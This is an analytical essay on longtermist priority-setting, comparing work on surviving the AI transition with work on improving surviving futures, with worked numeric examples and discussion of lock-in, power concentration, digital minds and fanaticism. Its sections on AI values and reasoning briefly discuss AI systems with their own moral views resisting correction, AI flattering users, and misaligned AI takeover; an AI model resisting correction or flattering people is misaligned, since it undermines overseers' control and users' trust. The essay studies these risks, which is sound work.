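An alignment method that makes AI systems obey their operators could prevent an AI takeover. It would also affect worlds where no takeover was going to happen, because operators would gain AI soldiers and officials that never refuse an order. This second effect would change Vs, the value of surviving futures, and could easily lower it. Such an effect is called a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is rather than in whether there is one.

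### Four kinds of lasting change

Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve that shows how much value civilisation produces each year. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, so a civilisation that lasts T more years and produces w a year on average is worth w·T. Ord then calculates how much the area changes if somebody shifts or stretches the curve. In the table, w₀ is this year's value and w_T is the value of civilisation's last year:

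| Change | What it means | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens d years earlier | (w_T − w₀)·d | −w₀·d |
| Speed-up | Everything happens k times as fast | (w_T − w)·(1 − 1/k)·T | −w·(1 − 1/k)·T |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount, b | b·T | does not apply |
| Enhancement | Every year is e times as good | (e − 1)·w·T | does not apply |

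An advancement skips d years at today's level. If something outside our control sets the end date, such as the Sun burning out, civilisation also gets d extra years at its final level. But if progress causes the end, for instance by producing a weapon that kills everyone, the end comes d years sooner and civilisation doesn't get those extra years.

Slowing down AI is an advancement in reverse, and it loses little value if the future is long. Ord calculates that if the future lasts a million years, bringing progress forward by a year is worth roughly as much as improving the odds of survival by one part in a million. In a forum discussion, also called *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he said he would expect reducing risk by that much to be easier than bringing AI forward by a year, especially without adding more risk than the year was worth.

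True speed-ups are probably rare. Farming made history move faster, but people invented it independently in at least five places, so the first farmers probably just made it start earlier. In the same discussion, MacAskill doubted that anything we do could speed up the whole future, because progress will eventually reach a plateau or a hard limit, and getting there sooner is an advancement rather than a speed-up.

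That leaves gains and enhancements as the main ways safety work could change the quality of surviving futures. Saving a species from extinction is a gain, because it adds about the same amount each year however large civilisation becomes. Giving better values to the AI systems that run a civilisation is an enhancement, because the benefit grows as the civilisation does.

### How much better a future has to be

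Averting a catastrophe has the same mathematical form as an enhancement. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is p·Vs. Raising p by Δp multiplies it by 1 + Δp/p, and making surviving futures better by a fraction g multiplies it by 1 + g. The two are worth the same when

g = Δp/p

In Ord's example, the probability of survival rises from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. One percentage point of survival is therefore worth as much as making surviving futures 1.25% better, and 0.01 points are worth as much as making them 0.0125% better. If the probability of survival is 10%, one point is worth as much as making surviving futures 10% better.

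Vs doesn't appear in this rule, so the choice between improving survival and improving quality doesn't depend on whether success leads to a modest future on Earth or to 10³⁰ digital lives. A project that adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of survival and one that makes surviving futures 0.0125% better are each worth 0.01v if Vs is 100v, or 100,000v if Vs is a billion v. A programme that helps people today and is worth 0.02v beats both projects in the first case and loses to both in the second. Assumptions about growth can therefore determine whether to work on the long-term future at all.

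The size of the future cancels out of the comparison between quality and survival only when the quality improvement is proportional. A fixed gain of 0.001v per century is a 0.1% improvement if each century is worth v, which is equivalent to raising the probability of survival by 0.08 percentage points. If growth makes each century worth a trillion v, the same gain is an improvement of one part in 10¹⁵. Someone who expects explosive growth should therefore give fixed gains much less weight relative to survival than someone who expects the future to resemble the present.

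Two earlier corrections also lower the exchange rate between survival and quality. If failed futures are worth 40% as much as successful ones, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as improving surviving futures by 0.75%, rather than 1.25%. If rescued futures are a sixth as good as the average surviving one, as in Forethought's two-state example, the figure falls from 1.25% to about 0.2%.

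By the same arithmetic, a project that raises p from 80% to 81% does more harm than good if it makes surviving futures more than 1/81, or about 1.2%, worse. Nobody can measure the quality of the long-term future to within 1.2%, so a project with a small effect on survival and an uncertain effect on quality could easily be harmful overall.

### Whether an improvement would last

In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, Andreas Mogensen raised the main objection to trajectory changes, which is that later generations can undo a reform, whereas extinction is permanent. He thought efforts to improve values or institutions are far more likely than efforts to prevent extinction to lose their effect over time, unless some event fixes those values or institutions in place.

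Ord adds that an improvement counts as lasting only if it would never have happened otherwise. If somebody would have made the same moral or scientific discovery fifty years later, making it now brings only fifty years of benefit. Reducing existential risk largely avoids this problem, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

To include both objections, let L be the chance that an improvement lasts and N the chance that it would not have happened anyway. The break-even rule becomes

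g = Δp / (p·L·N)

With L at 10%, N at 50% and p at 80%, an improvement has to make surviving futures 25% better to be worth as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. The risk that civilisation later dies out for some other reason doesn't affect this comparison, because it reduces the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion.

MacAskill replied to Mogensen that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Lock-in means the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power for a very long time. He described two ways it could happen. First, AI could enforce institutions. Today's dictatorships weaken when rulers die, officials lose faith or successors disagree, but an AI system could keep the same goals indefinitely, and a ruler with advanced medicine might never die. Second, if star systems turn out to be easier to defend than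 to attack, whoever settles one first could keep it.

Smaller decisions might matter by influencing one of these events. MacAskill compared this to billiards, where one ball moves another. For example, a law on the rights of digital minds might last only ten years, but any AI-run institutions that formed during that time could preserve its principles for much longer.

Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. MacAskill's comparison is also weaker evidence about AI safety than it seems, because he mainly meant the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth. A takeover by misaligned AI would leave the AI in existence and would itself be a kind of lock-in. Comparing work on survival with work on the quality of surviving futures requires an estimate of how likely lock-in is if people stay in control,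 and neither Mogensen nor MacAskill gave one.

The speed of growth matters here, although the size of the future does not. If AI leads to space settlement and powerful automated institutions in the next few decades rather than the distant future, people alive today have a better chance of influencing what those institutions preserve. Explosive growth therefore raises L, which makes work on quality more valuable relative to work on survival.

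In the discussion of Ord's chapter, MacAskill argued that improvements might never happen by themselves because future people might not want them. For example, if happiness is what matters but the people in charge care only about satisfying preferences, they might know all the arguments and still refuse to change. Ord answered that he might count permanent control by people with the wrong moral system as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, preventing such control raises p but does not change Vs.

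Whether a lock-in is called an existential catastrophe doesn't affect the total as long as an estimate counts the loss once, but treating every lock-in as a catastrophe exaggerates the small ones. MacAskill thought survival was close to a yes-or-no matter, since civilisation will probably either die out fairly soon or last for a very long time, whereas its average quality could fall anywhere between the best and worst possible. A lock-in that destroys 30% of the value of a successful future isn't an existential catastrophe. Reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth about 0.3 times as much as the same reduction in the probability of a complete loss. Of the changes he examined, Ord was most enthusiastic about reducing existential risk, with enhancements second.

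### The values that AI systems have

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that advanced AI should have good, reflective values as well as being corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off. Forethought hopes that well-chosen values would help whether or not alignment succeeds. If it fails and AI takes over, the future might still be good, which would raise Vf. If it succeeds, AI could guide society towards what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state in which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks this would probably require very low existential risk, room for many moral views and careful decisions about the biggest questions.

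AI that acts on its own moral views might resist correction, which would make a takeover more likely. If the probability of survival is 80%, lowering it by one percentage point is worthwhile only if surviving futures become about 1.3% better or failed ones improve enough to make up the difference. Developers might also choose the wrong values and make them hard to change. MacAskill advises assuming that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, which is a good reason to choose values that can develop rather than a fixed moral code.

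People who agree about preventing an AI catastrophe may still disagree about what a good outcome is. Fin Moorhouse wrote in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of MacAskill's series, that some people think a great future must be recognisably human in its values, while others think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. A technique that kept AI permanently loyal to human wishes would raise Vs on the first view and might lower it on the second. Moorhouse thought the two sides might be able to compromise.

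### Whether AI would help people think

Aligned AI could help people discover moral mistakes, or it could flatter them and serve whatever aims they already have. According to Forethought, it might make public reasoning worse if people fall for persuasive but false ideas, fail to keep up with the pace of change, or use it to entrench their existing beliefs. But people could also use it to become more curious and better informed.

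Moorhouse saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't reason about ethics as people do. In practice, a skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of examples with undisputed right answers, as in mathematics. People often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so training might reward an AI system for telling them what they want to hear.

Another participant feared that AI could set philosophy back by producing plausible bad arguments faster than good ones, and by persuading people that their own bad ideas were sound. Someone else replied that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophy needs only thought while science has to wait for experiments, and added that AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far. Fast progress still requires someone to tell good arguments from bad ones, and that skill is hard to train. So AI could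 speed up ethics a great deal, but the reply gives little reason to expect that ordinary alignment training will make it do so.

Safety research that stops AI from flattering or deceiving its users should raise both p and Vs, because honest systems are easier to supervise and give better advice. Research that only makes AI follow instructions could help with supervision without improving its advice.

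### Who ends up with power

A dictator needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. Obedient AI could replace these people, so solving alignment might make dictatorship easier to establish and much easier to maintain. Forethought notes that many people worry about autocracy but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

Some safety measures could increase this danger directly. Suppose p is 80%, and 10% of surviving futures are dictatorships worth a tenth as much as free ones. A government then takes over all AI development to stop companies racing each other. If this raises p to 81% but also raises the share of dictatorships to 12%, surviving futures become about 2% worse on average. That exceeds the 1.2% limit, so the takeover does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest increase in the risk of tyranny can outweigh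 a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival.

Central control might also reduce the risk of a coup if it came with courts, inspectors and several independent groups that could stop the system. Its effect on Vs depends much more on these checks than on how many companies build AI.

In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John gave a "cynical and oversimplified" description of trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. That seems unfair to measures that spread power more widely or keep decisions open, but it fits attempts to give AI one group's moral views rather well. John added that powerful people compete fiercely for power today but mostly ignore the distant future, so changes that shift power only later might meet less resistance.

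### Digital minds and space

If most future minds are digital, treating them slightly better could raise Vs a lot. Suppose that 90% of digital minds have good lives and 10% have equally bad ones, so that average welfare is 0.8. Reducing the share with bad lives to 9% raises average welfare to 0.82, or by 2.5%. If p is 80%, that is worth as much as raising p to 82%. MacAskill tentatively estimates that, given our uncertainty about ethics, suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If it counts for five times as much, the same reduction raises average welfare from 0.4 to 0.46, or by 15%, which is worth as much as raising p to 92%.

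Safety work might help or hurt future digital minds. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, someone asked whether certain approaches to alignment could be bad for them. If AI systems have welfare, testing them under stress, confining them or training them to accept any treatment could harm them, and these practices could become normal. But giving AI systems legal rights before anyone knows whether they are safe could help misaligned ones gain money and influence. Research on how to tell whether a system is suffering avoids much of this conflict between welfare and safety, because it doesn't require giving the system any power.

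Forethought expects people to oppose rights for digital workers, even if granting them would be the right choice in the long run, because those who benefit from digital labour have a reason to deny that they owe these workers anything.

Rules for space could also have lasting effects, and they would become urgent if AI made settlement possible within decades. Forethought points out that governments will soon decide who owns minerals from asteroids, which could set a precedent for dividing up other star systems. Hardly anyone has a stake in those systems yet, so sensible proposals might face little resistance.

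A sceptic in the 2026 discussion objected that countries have signed few space treaties, that a dominant power could ignore them and that later governments or companies could override them. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold. He thought that some useful policies don't depend on treaties and that planning was worthwhile because settlement could begin within decades. But he didn't consider space governance the next big priority. If first settlers can defend what they take, influencing who goes first and what their AI systems value may matter more than any earlier agreement.

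### Time bought for deliberation

Pausing AI development gives researchers more time to prevent a takeover, and society more time to decide what it wants. Under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of speed and safety, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk per century, a ten-year pause is worth the delay if it makes surviving futures at least 0.01% better. If those dangers carry a 20% risk per century, the improvement must be at least about 2.3%.

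Participants in the 2026 discussion debated at length when to pause AI development. One wanted to pause immediately and proposed using the time to study how philosophy makes progress, make AI with moral views of its own safer, and persuade AI companies to take such questions seriously. Another thought a pause could be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help with this work, and would prefer an international pause in two years to one now.

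The first participant replied that an early pause would set a precedent and build the institutions for a later one. The second feared that people would see nothing useful come of an early pause and refuse to pause again, and thought that almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after the release of GPT-4.

Their disagreement depends partly on whether AI will become good at philosophy as quickly as it becomes good at technology. If it doesn't, people would enter a late pause with powerful new technologies and little extra wisdom about using them. Even good AI philosophers might not shorten the process much. Stefan Torges says in Forethought's newsletter that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

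### The case for working on quality directly

MacAskill argues that improving surviving futures deserves about as much priority as survival. His argument uses Forethought's model, in which the value of the future is S (Surviving) times F (Flourishing). MacAskill and Trammell compare the benefits of raising each one from several starting points:

| S | F | Adding one point to F, compared with one point to S | Removing 1% of F's shortfall, compared with 1% of S's |
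|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The last column equals S(1 − F)/(F(1 − S)), which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all existential risk this century.

A pessimist about AI gets a very different answer. Greg Colbourn told the symposium that misaligned superintelligence has about a 90% chance of wiping out life on Earth this century unless the world enforces a moratorium. That puts S at no more than 10%. If F is also 10%, the two problems are equally large, and if F is 50%, the survival problem is nine times as large. People who disagree about this choice should compare their estimates of S and F before arguing about growth.

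MacAskill's figure for F is low because he thinks near-best futures are a narrow target. He and Moorhouse consider three ways the future could turn out near-best: many kinds of society could be about equally good, most people could work out what was best and aim for it, or a few people could do so and trade with everyone else. They doubt that any of these is likely. A future could also fall short if its value is the product of many factors and it does only moderately well on each. For example, seven independent factors at 70% each give a value of about 8%.

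A future with a low F can still be wonderful. If the best feasible future is worth 10²⁰v, a future with an F of 0.001% is worth 10¹⁵v. Moorhouse warned that calling such a future nearly worthless misses how much better it could be than the present.

F would be much higher if there were a limit to how much value a future can have. MacAskill asked the symposium to imagine a large, happy civilisation, free from war, that stays in the Solar System and ends when the Sun dies in about five billion years. Our descendants could reach about 10²² stars, so if value is proportional to resources, this civilisation achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. He found that very hard to believe. He also found it problematic to prefer a gamble with a 10% chance of a civilisation twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction to having this one for certain, even though the gamble has twice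 the expected value under the same assumption.

He added that views on which value levels off have serious problems too. But if value levels off at about the size of the Solar System, most reasonably good futures are close to the best, and survival becomes the main priority. Growth beyond that point would then add little to the value of reducing AI risk. The largest estimates of Vs therefore depend on value not leveling off that early, and the same assumption makes F small.

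Forethought expects work on quality to stay neglected because people want to survive and care much less about subtle moral mistakes in the distant future. It calculates that, at $10 million a life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. In the symposium, Christopher Clay objected that the $10 million figure reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than public feeling, and Tremlett thought officials designed it for far smaller trade-offs. These criticisms weaken the dollar estimate but not the observation that almost nobody lobbies for a good distribution of distant stars. Preventing autocracy is much less neglected. David Moss suggested that a goal such as promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing AI risk, though his team's early research didn't support this.

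### Whether anyone can do it

MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case. Some improvements go against the interests of people alive today. A single company can pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems and rules for space need laws and often international agreement. Many of the problems arise late in the AI transition, when AI will do most of the thinking and early human work may be irrelevant. Forethought accepts that this can justify a large discount, but points out that even a 90% discount can leave a high expected value. The work might take years to produce results, so it looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

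Forethought replies that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about a hundred. If each doubling of effort solves a tenth of an ordinary problem, it solves only 1% of a problem ten times harder, so solving a tenth of the harder problem would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort. A single doubling would nearly solve a problem ten times easier, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. This is a reasonable guide for problems that effort can solve, but it doesn't address Mogensen's objection, because more initial progress doesn't stop an improvement from washing out.

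MacAskill is most persuaded by the argument that AI safety itself looked hopeless a decade ago. There were few jobs and hardly anything to fund, but research and new organisations turned it into a field with dozens of places to work. This shows that a neglected subject can grow quickly. It is weaker evidence that work on the quality of surviving futures would succeed, because the number of organisations doesn't measure how much the risk has fallen.

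During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, the March 2025 forum event that included the symposium, one participant noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. *jackva's quick takes* argued that the debate had little practical use, because few projects predictably do more for survival than for the quality of the future, or the reverse. Research on honest AI and safeguards against coups support this objection, since they probably improve both. The distinction does matter when deciding whether to centralise AI development, whether to give AI its own moral values and when to pause, because the two goals can conflict in these cases.

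Aiming for the best futures may also be a mistake if we will probably miss them. A participant in the 2026 discussion thought society should instead keep improving, even if it never reached an ideal future. Moorhouse agreed that trying to maximise the chance of a great future could lead to terrible plans, such as giving one group all the power and hoping that it chooses well. He hoped that aiming for great futures and making steady improvements would usually require the same actions, such as opposing concentrated power. The participant pointed him to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes moves society away from the ideal.

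## A full calculation under competing assumptions

Suppose a safety project lowers the risk of failure in the AI transition by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand. The following calculation of its value is only an illustration, with round numbers for the four scenarios and invented weights.

| What follows success | Value | Weight | Contribution to the project's value |
|---|---|---|---|
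| Ordinary continuation | 10²v | 40% | 0.004v |
| A rich Earth | 10³v | 30% | 0.03v |
| Digital minds in the Solar System | 10⁹v | 20% | 20,000v |
| Interstellar settlement | 10²⁰v | 10% | 10¹⁵v |

If failure is worth nothing, each contribution is the value times the weight times 0.0001. The value of ordinary continuation is about what the Simple Model gives with a later risk of 1% per century. The rich Earth faces the same risk, but each century is ten times as good. The other two values are low compared with estimates in the literature. Newberry's estimate for the Solar System alone is 10²⁰v, and it was still 10¹¹v after the four invented discounts applied earlier.

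Altogether, success is worth about 10¹⁹v and the project about 10¹⁵v. If interstellar settlement counts as worthless, the project is worth about 20,000v. If digital minds in the Solar System count as worthless too, it is worth 0.034v, or about three and a half years like the present ones. (Ruling out both scenarios and sharing their weight between the other two would give 0.049v.)

Even the smallest of these totals may justify the project. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill assume, this much safety would cost about $10 billion. Spending that money on malaria nets would save about 2.5 million lives, or 0.00025v at ten billion lives per century. The project would therefore do over a hundred times as much good as nets, even without digital minds or space settlement. But Greaves and MacAskill's Δp could be a hundred times too high. In that case the project would be only slightly better than nets,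 and the choice between them would depend on the last two scenarios.

### Correcting the estimate

The 10¹⁵v is simply Δp·Vs. A fuller version, which leaves out any change to failed futures, is

Gain = Δp·(Vr − Vf) + p·ΔVs

Here Vr is the average value of the rescued futures, Vf is what those same worlds would have been worth if they had failed, and ΔVs is the change in worlds that would have survived anyway. The table makes one correction at a time and keeps the earlier ones, with p at 80%:

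| | All four scenarios | Interstellar settlement worth nothing | Last two scenarios worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δp·Vs | 10¹⁵v | 20,000v | 0.034v |
| Failure is worth 40% as much as success | 6 × 10¹⁴v | 12,000v | 0.02v |
| Rescued futures are a sixth as good as average | 10¹⁴v | 2,000v | 0.0034v |
| Other surviving futures become 0.001% worse | 2 × 10¹³v | 400v | 0.0007v |

The 40% figure is based on the assumption that an AI civilisation would expand wherever a human one would. If failure instead left people living under AI rule on Earth, in a future worth 40v, the correction would be only 0.004v. That is more than a tenth of the smallest total, but it makes no visible difference to the other two.

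The one-sixth figure comes from Forethought's example of well-run and badly run worlds. When all four scenarios are included, applying it has the same effect as lowering the weight on interstellar settlement in the rescued worlds from 10% to 1.7%.

Together, these two corrections can make the project's value negative. The table assumes that failure in a badly run world is worth 40% of what success would be worth in that same world. But the quality of an AI civilisation might not depend on how well people governed beforehand. If failure is always worth 40% of the average success, a rescue replaces a future worth 0.4 × Vs with one worth about 0.17 × Vs. The project's value is then about −2.3 × 10¹⁴v.

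The last correction is tiny, but it applies to the 80% of worlds that would have survived anyway, while the project saves only 0.01% of worlds. If futures in that larger group became 0.002% worse rather than 0.001%, the project would do more harm than good in every column.

Together, the three corrections divide each total by about fifty, while the totals in the top row differ by a factor of about 30,000 trillion. The choice of scenarios therefore affects the size of the estimate far more than the corrections do, but the corrections can change its sign.

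### Why an unlikely scenario decides the total

Someone who thinks a 10% probability of interstellar settlement is far too high could lower it to one in a billion. The scenario would then contribute ten million v, still 500 times as much as the other three combined. Digital minds in the Solar System would contribute more only if the probability of interstellar settlement fell below two in a trillion. Nobody has evidence that can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of settling other stars from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

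Using a smooth range of outcomes instead of four scenarios doesn't solve the problem. Vasco Grilo's figure of 1.4 × 10⁵² expected future lives comes from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every power of ten between a lower and an upper bound the same probability. He took both bounds, 10²³ and 10⁵⁴ lives, from Newberry. The mean is

(10⁵⁴ − 10²³) / ln(10⁵⁴/10²³) = 1.4 × 10⁵²

The median is only about 3 × 10³⁸. Ninety per cent of the mean comes from the highest tenfold range of values, which has a probability of about 3%. Raising the upper bound tenfold makes the mean almost ten times as large, while multiplying the lower bound by ten billion increases the mean by only about half. If civilisation could compute more efficiently by waiting for the universe to cool, the upper bound might be 10³⁰ times higher, and the mean would rise by almost the same factor.

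The shape of the distribution matters just as much. If each power of ten is a tenth as likely as the one below it, as in one version of the Pareto distribution, the mean with the same two bounds is about 7 × 10²⁴ lives, lower by a factor of 2 × 10²⁷. Both shapes are common ways of representing ignorance about a quantity, and there is no data on the size of galactic civilisations for choosing between them.

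Rethink Priorities ran into this problem with its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a 2023 software tool that compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations of values. In most of them, a project to reduce existential risk changes nothing, because no catastrophe was coming or the project failed to stop one. In a few, it saves a civilisation that goes on to spread through the galaxy. In a few others, it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

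When users allow a long future, the average switches between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilizes only after billions of draws. The result depends mostly on how long our descendants survive and how fast they spread, and very little on the welfare of each individual.

The project in the worked example has a one-in-100,000 chance of bringing about an interstellar future that would otherwise be lost. A set of 150,000 draws would contain 1.5 such cases on average, but more than a fifth of sets would contain none and so leave out nearly all of the 10¹⁵v.

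The 2023 model also draws each quantity independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds that settle space quickly, their expected value might be massively negative. For example, suppose the project raises the survival probability by 0.012 points in the first three scenarios and lowers it by 0.008 points in the interstellar one. The average is still a gain of 0.01 points, but the project is now worth −8 × 10¹⁴v. The project could backfire this way if space settlement required very capable AI and the project mainly slowed the most careful developers.

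### Ways of handling extreme scenarios

One response is to accept the figure of 10¹⁵v, which leads towards what philosophers call fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines this as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some payoff large enough to make a gamble with that probability of the payoff better than the certain benefit.

The main argument for fanaticism starts with a guaranteed benefit, which can be swapped for one that is ten times as large and 99% as likely. That seems a good deal, and so does each further swap on the same terms. After 2,062 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the original benefit has to refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

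The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* explains that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept an odd consequence, which is that for some pair of almost identical probabilities, a trivial benefit at the slightly higher probability is better than an astronomical benefit at the slightly lower one.

But accepting every swap is very demanding. If success is worth 10¹⁹v, society should be willing to give up everything of value in this century to reduce AI risk by one part in ten million trillion. That decision would depend almost entirely on the figure for interstellar settlement, the least reliable number in the calculation.

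#### Discounting small probabilities

An estimator could ignore any outcome less likely than, say, one in a million. This rule would keep interstellar settlement in the worked example, because the project has a one-in-100,000 chance of making the difference. But if the estimator split that scenario into a thousand equally likely versions, by the number of stars people settle, each would fall below the threshold and the estimate would lose the whole 10¹⁵v.

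The rule also gives different verdicts on a programme and on the individual donations that fund it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe, which the donor should ignore under the rule. A hundred million such donations together have a one-in-10,000 chance, which is large enough to count.

A gentler version gives extreme outcomes less weight without removing them. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes a newer cross-cause model, includes a profile that counts most outcomes in full and discounts the top 2.5%, a threshold it describes as a judgement call. The project in the worked example averts a catastrophe in only 1 of 10,000 cases, so applying the same rule to all its possible outcomes would discount all of its benefits, even those from ordinary continuation.

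Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the more plausible ways of limiting the influence of tiny probabilities survive these objections, and that some of the difficulties affect fanatics too. Christian Tarsney suggests a middle position called permissivism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, it allows preferences to be incomplete, and therefore neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. It avoids the worst implications of both sides, but a funder who accepts it may still not know whether to pay for the project.

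#### Putting a limit on value

If we cap the value of any scenario at a million v, the last two scenarios are worth a million v each and the project is worth about 30v. If we cap it at a trillion v, the project is worth about ten million v. The estimate depends largely on the cap, and nobody knows what the cap should be.

A limit also makes improvements worthless once a civilisation has reached it. Curing a disease that afflicts billions of people would add nothing to the measured value of a civilisation worth a billion v. A smoother limit, where extra value counts for less and less, can rank an option higher even when it is worse for everybody. Suppose a civilisation three times as good counts as less than twice as good. The rule would then rank a certain welfare of 1 for everyone above an even chance of 3 or 0 for everyone, although the gamble gives each person an expected welfare of 1.5.

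#### Cutting off the horizon

By default, the 2023 model from Rethink Priorities counts nothing after the year 3023, though users can extend the period, and limits the population until then to what Earth can support. With these default settings, ordinary continuation in the worked example would be worth about 9.5v. If the other three scenarios all looked like the rich Earth until 3023, they would be worth about 95v each, and the project would be worth about 0.006v.

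If growth is explosive, the estimate depends more on the population limit than on the cut-off date. At 30% annual growth, output reaches a trillion times today's level in 105 years, almost nine centuries before the cut-off. If the Solar System held Newberry's 10²³ digital minds for those nine centuries, they would be worth nearly 10¹⁴v. A thousand-year horizon therefore keeps estimates modest only if growth is slow or something else keeps the population small.

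A fixed date is also hard to defend ethically, because it gives full weight to someone living in 3022 and none to someone living in 3024. The better argument for it is that nobody can predict a project's effects that far ahead, although extinction, at least, would be permanent.

When Rethink Priorities launched a fund in May 2026 to divide donations between causes, its newer model weighted six periods separately, with the last starting 500 years from now. Staff confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero on the last period can make it outweigh the others. If nearly all the value of interstellar settlement comes after 500 years, the project is still worth 10¹³v with a weight of 1% on that period.

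The newer model limits this effect by dividing influence between 14 worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Five of them, with 30% of the total weight, exclude everything beyond 100 years. The model combines several methods of compromise, including one based on bargaining, so that these five still affect the budget. Averaging the worldviews' estimates would hardly limit the effect, because 70% of 10¹⁵v is still an enormous number. The result therefore depends on which worldviews the model includes and how much weight it gives each one.

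Staff also acknowledged that the far-future estimates assume a time of perils, when risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly.

Another possibility is to give estimates gradually less weight the further ahead they reach. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes research on how uncertainty increases with time, which could justify this. But interstellar settlement would need a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to contribute no more than the two Earthbound scenarios, and no record of past forecasts could establish a number that small.

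#### Reporting each scenario separately

An estimator can also keep the scenarios separate and report the project's value in each. The 0.01-point cut is worth 0.01v if ordinary continuation is certain, 0.1v on a rich Earth, 100,000v with digital minds in the Solar System and 10¹⁶v with interstellar settlement. If failure would kill everyone, the cut also saves an expected 800,000 people alive today in all four scenarios.

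Suppose the same money could pay for something else worth 0.05v. The safety project is better in every scenario except ordinary continuation, so for a funder who accepts the weights, it has a 60% chance of being the better choice. A project that reduced the risk by one in a billion would be better only in the last two scenarios, and the funder would have to decide whether to rely on them.

Someone still has to make the decision after using this method, and readers could pick the scenario that supports what they already believe. But it is the best way to publish an estimate, because readers can see which assumption they would have to reject to change the answer. They can also apply their own discount or limit, which they couldn't do if they saw only 10¹⁵v.

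### Mistakes to check for

Some errors can change an estimate by many powers of ten and still leave calculations that look reasonable:

| Mistake | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting success with growth that would also follow failure | Faster growth raises Vs while Vf stays at zero, even if failure means that AI takes over and expands | Estimate growth in both cases and count the difference |
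| Counting output as welfare | The same people become a thousand times richer and count as a thousand times better off | Use a utility function, or show that the output supports more minds |
| Ignoring the ceiling | Output grows by the same percentage for ever | Let growth level off at a stated limit |
| Leaving out later risk | The number of future lives is just population times duration | Multiply each century's value by the chance of reaching it |
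| Using the average future for rescued ones | The same Vs applies to all worlds, although the risk is highest in badly run ones | Estimate Vr separately |
| Counting one effect in both p and Vs | Preventing a permanent dictatorship raises the survival probability and also the quality of surviving futures | Classify each outcome as success or failure once |

Ignoring the ceiling can make the expected value of the future infinite. Muñoz Morán notes that this makes most comparisons between scenarios pointless. A project that lowers the risk by one in a trillion would be worth as much as one that eliminates it.

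Later risk can be just as important. Thorstad recalculated three of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of future lives. He generously assumed that each region would hold its full population from the start:

| Region | Without later risk | 0.1% per century | 1% per century | 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10²² | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
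| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Even a 0.1% risk removes more than 99.9% of the lives in the Solar System estimate.

Later risk can also change which project looks best. Thorstad re-examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that reduces biological risk by 1%. With the highest of their three estimates of that risk, the programme costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century and assumes the programme works only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health work.

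A small reduction in risk can also be much harder to achieve than it sounds. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives if humanity could otherwise last another billion years on Earth. Thorstad points out that this calculation combines the risk over all ten million centuries into a single number. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires the risk to be below about two in a million per century. An estimate of Δp for the AI transition avoids this problem only if it covers the transition alone and Vs accounts for later risk.

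Double counting is easy because definitions of survival differ. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts a lock-in to a nearly worthless future as a failure to survive, whereas other estimates count only extinction. Suppose humanity goes extinct in 20 of 100 equally likely worlds, falls under a permanent dictatorship worth nothing in 8, and has a future worth 100v in each of the other 72. A project that turns one of the dictatorships into a future worth 100v adds 1v to the expected value.

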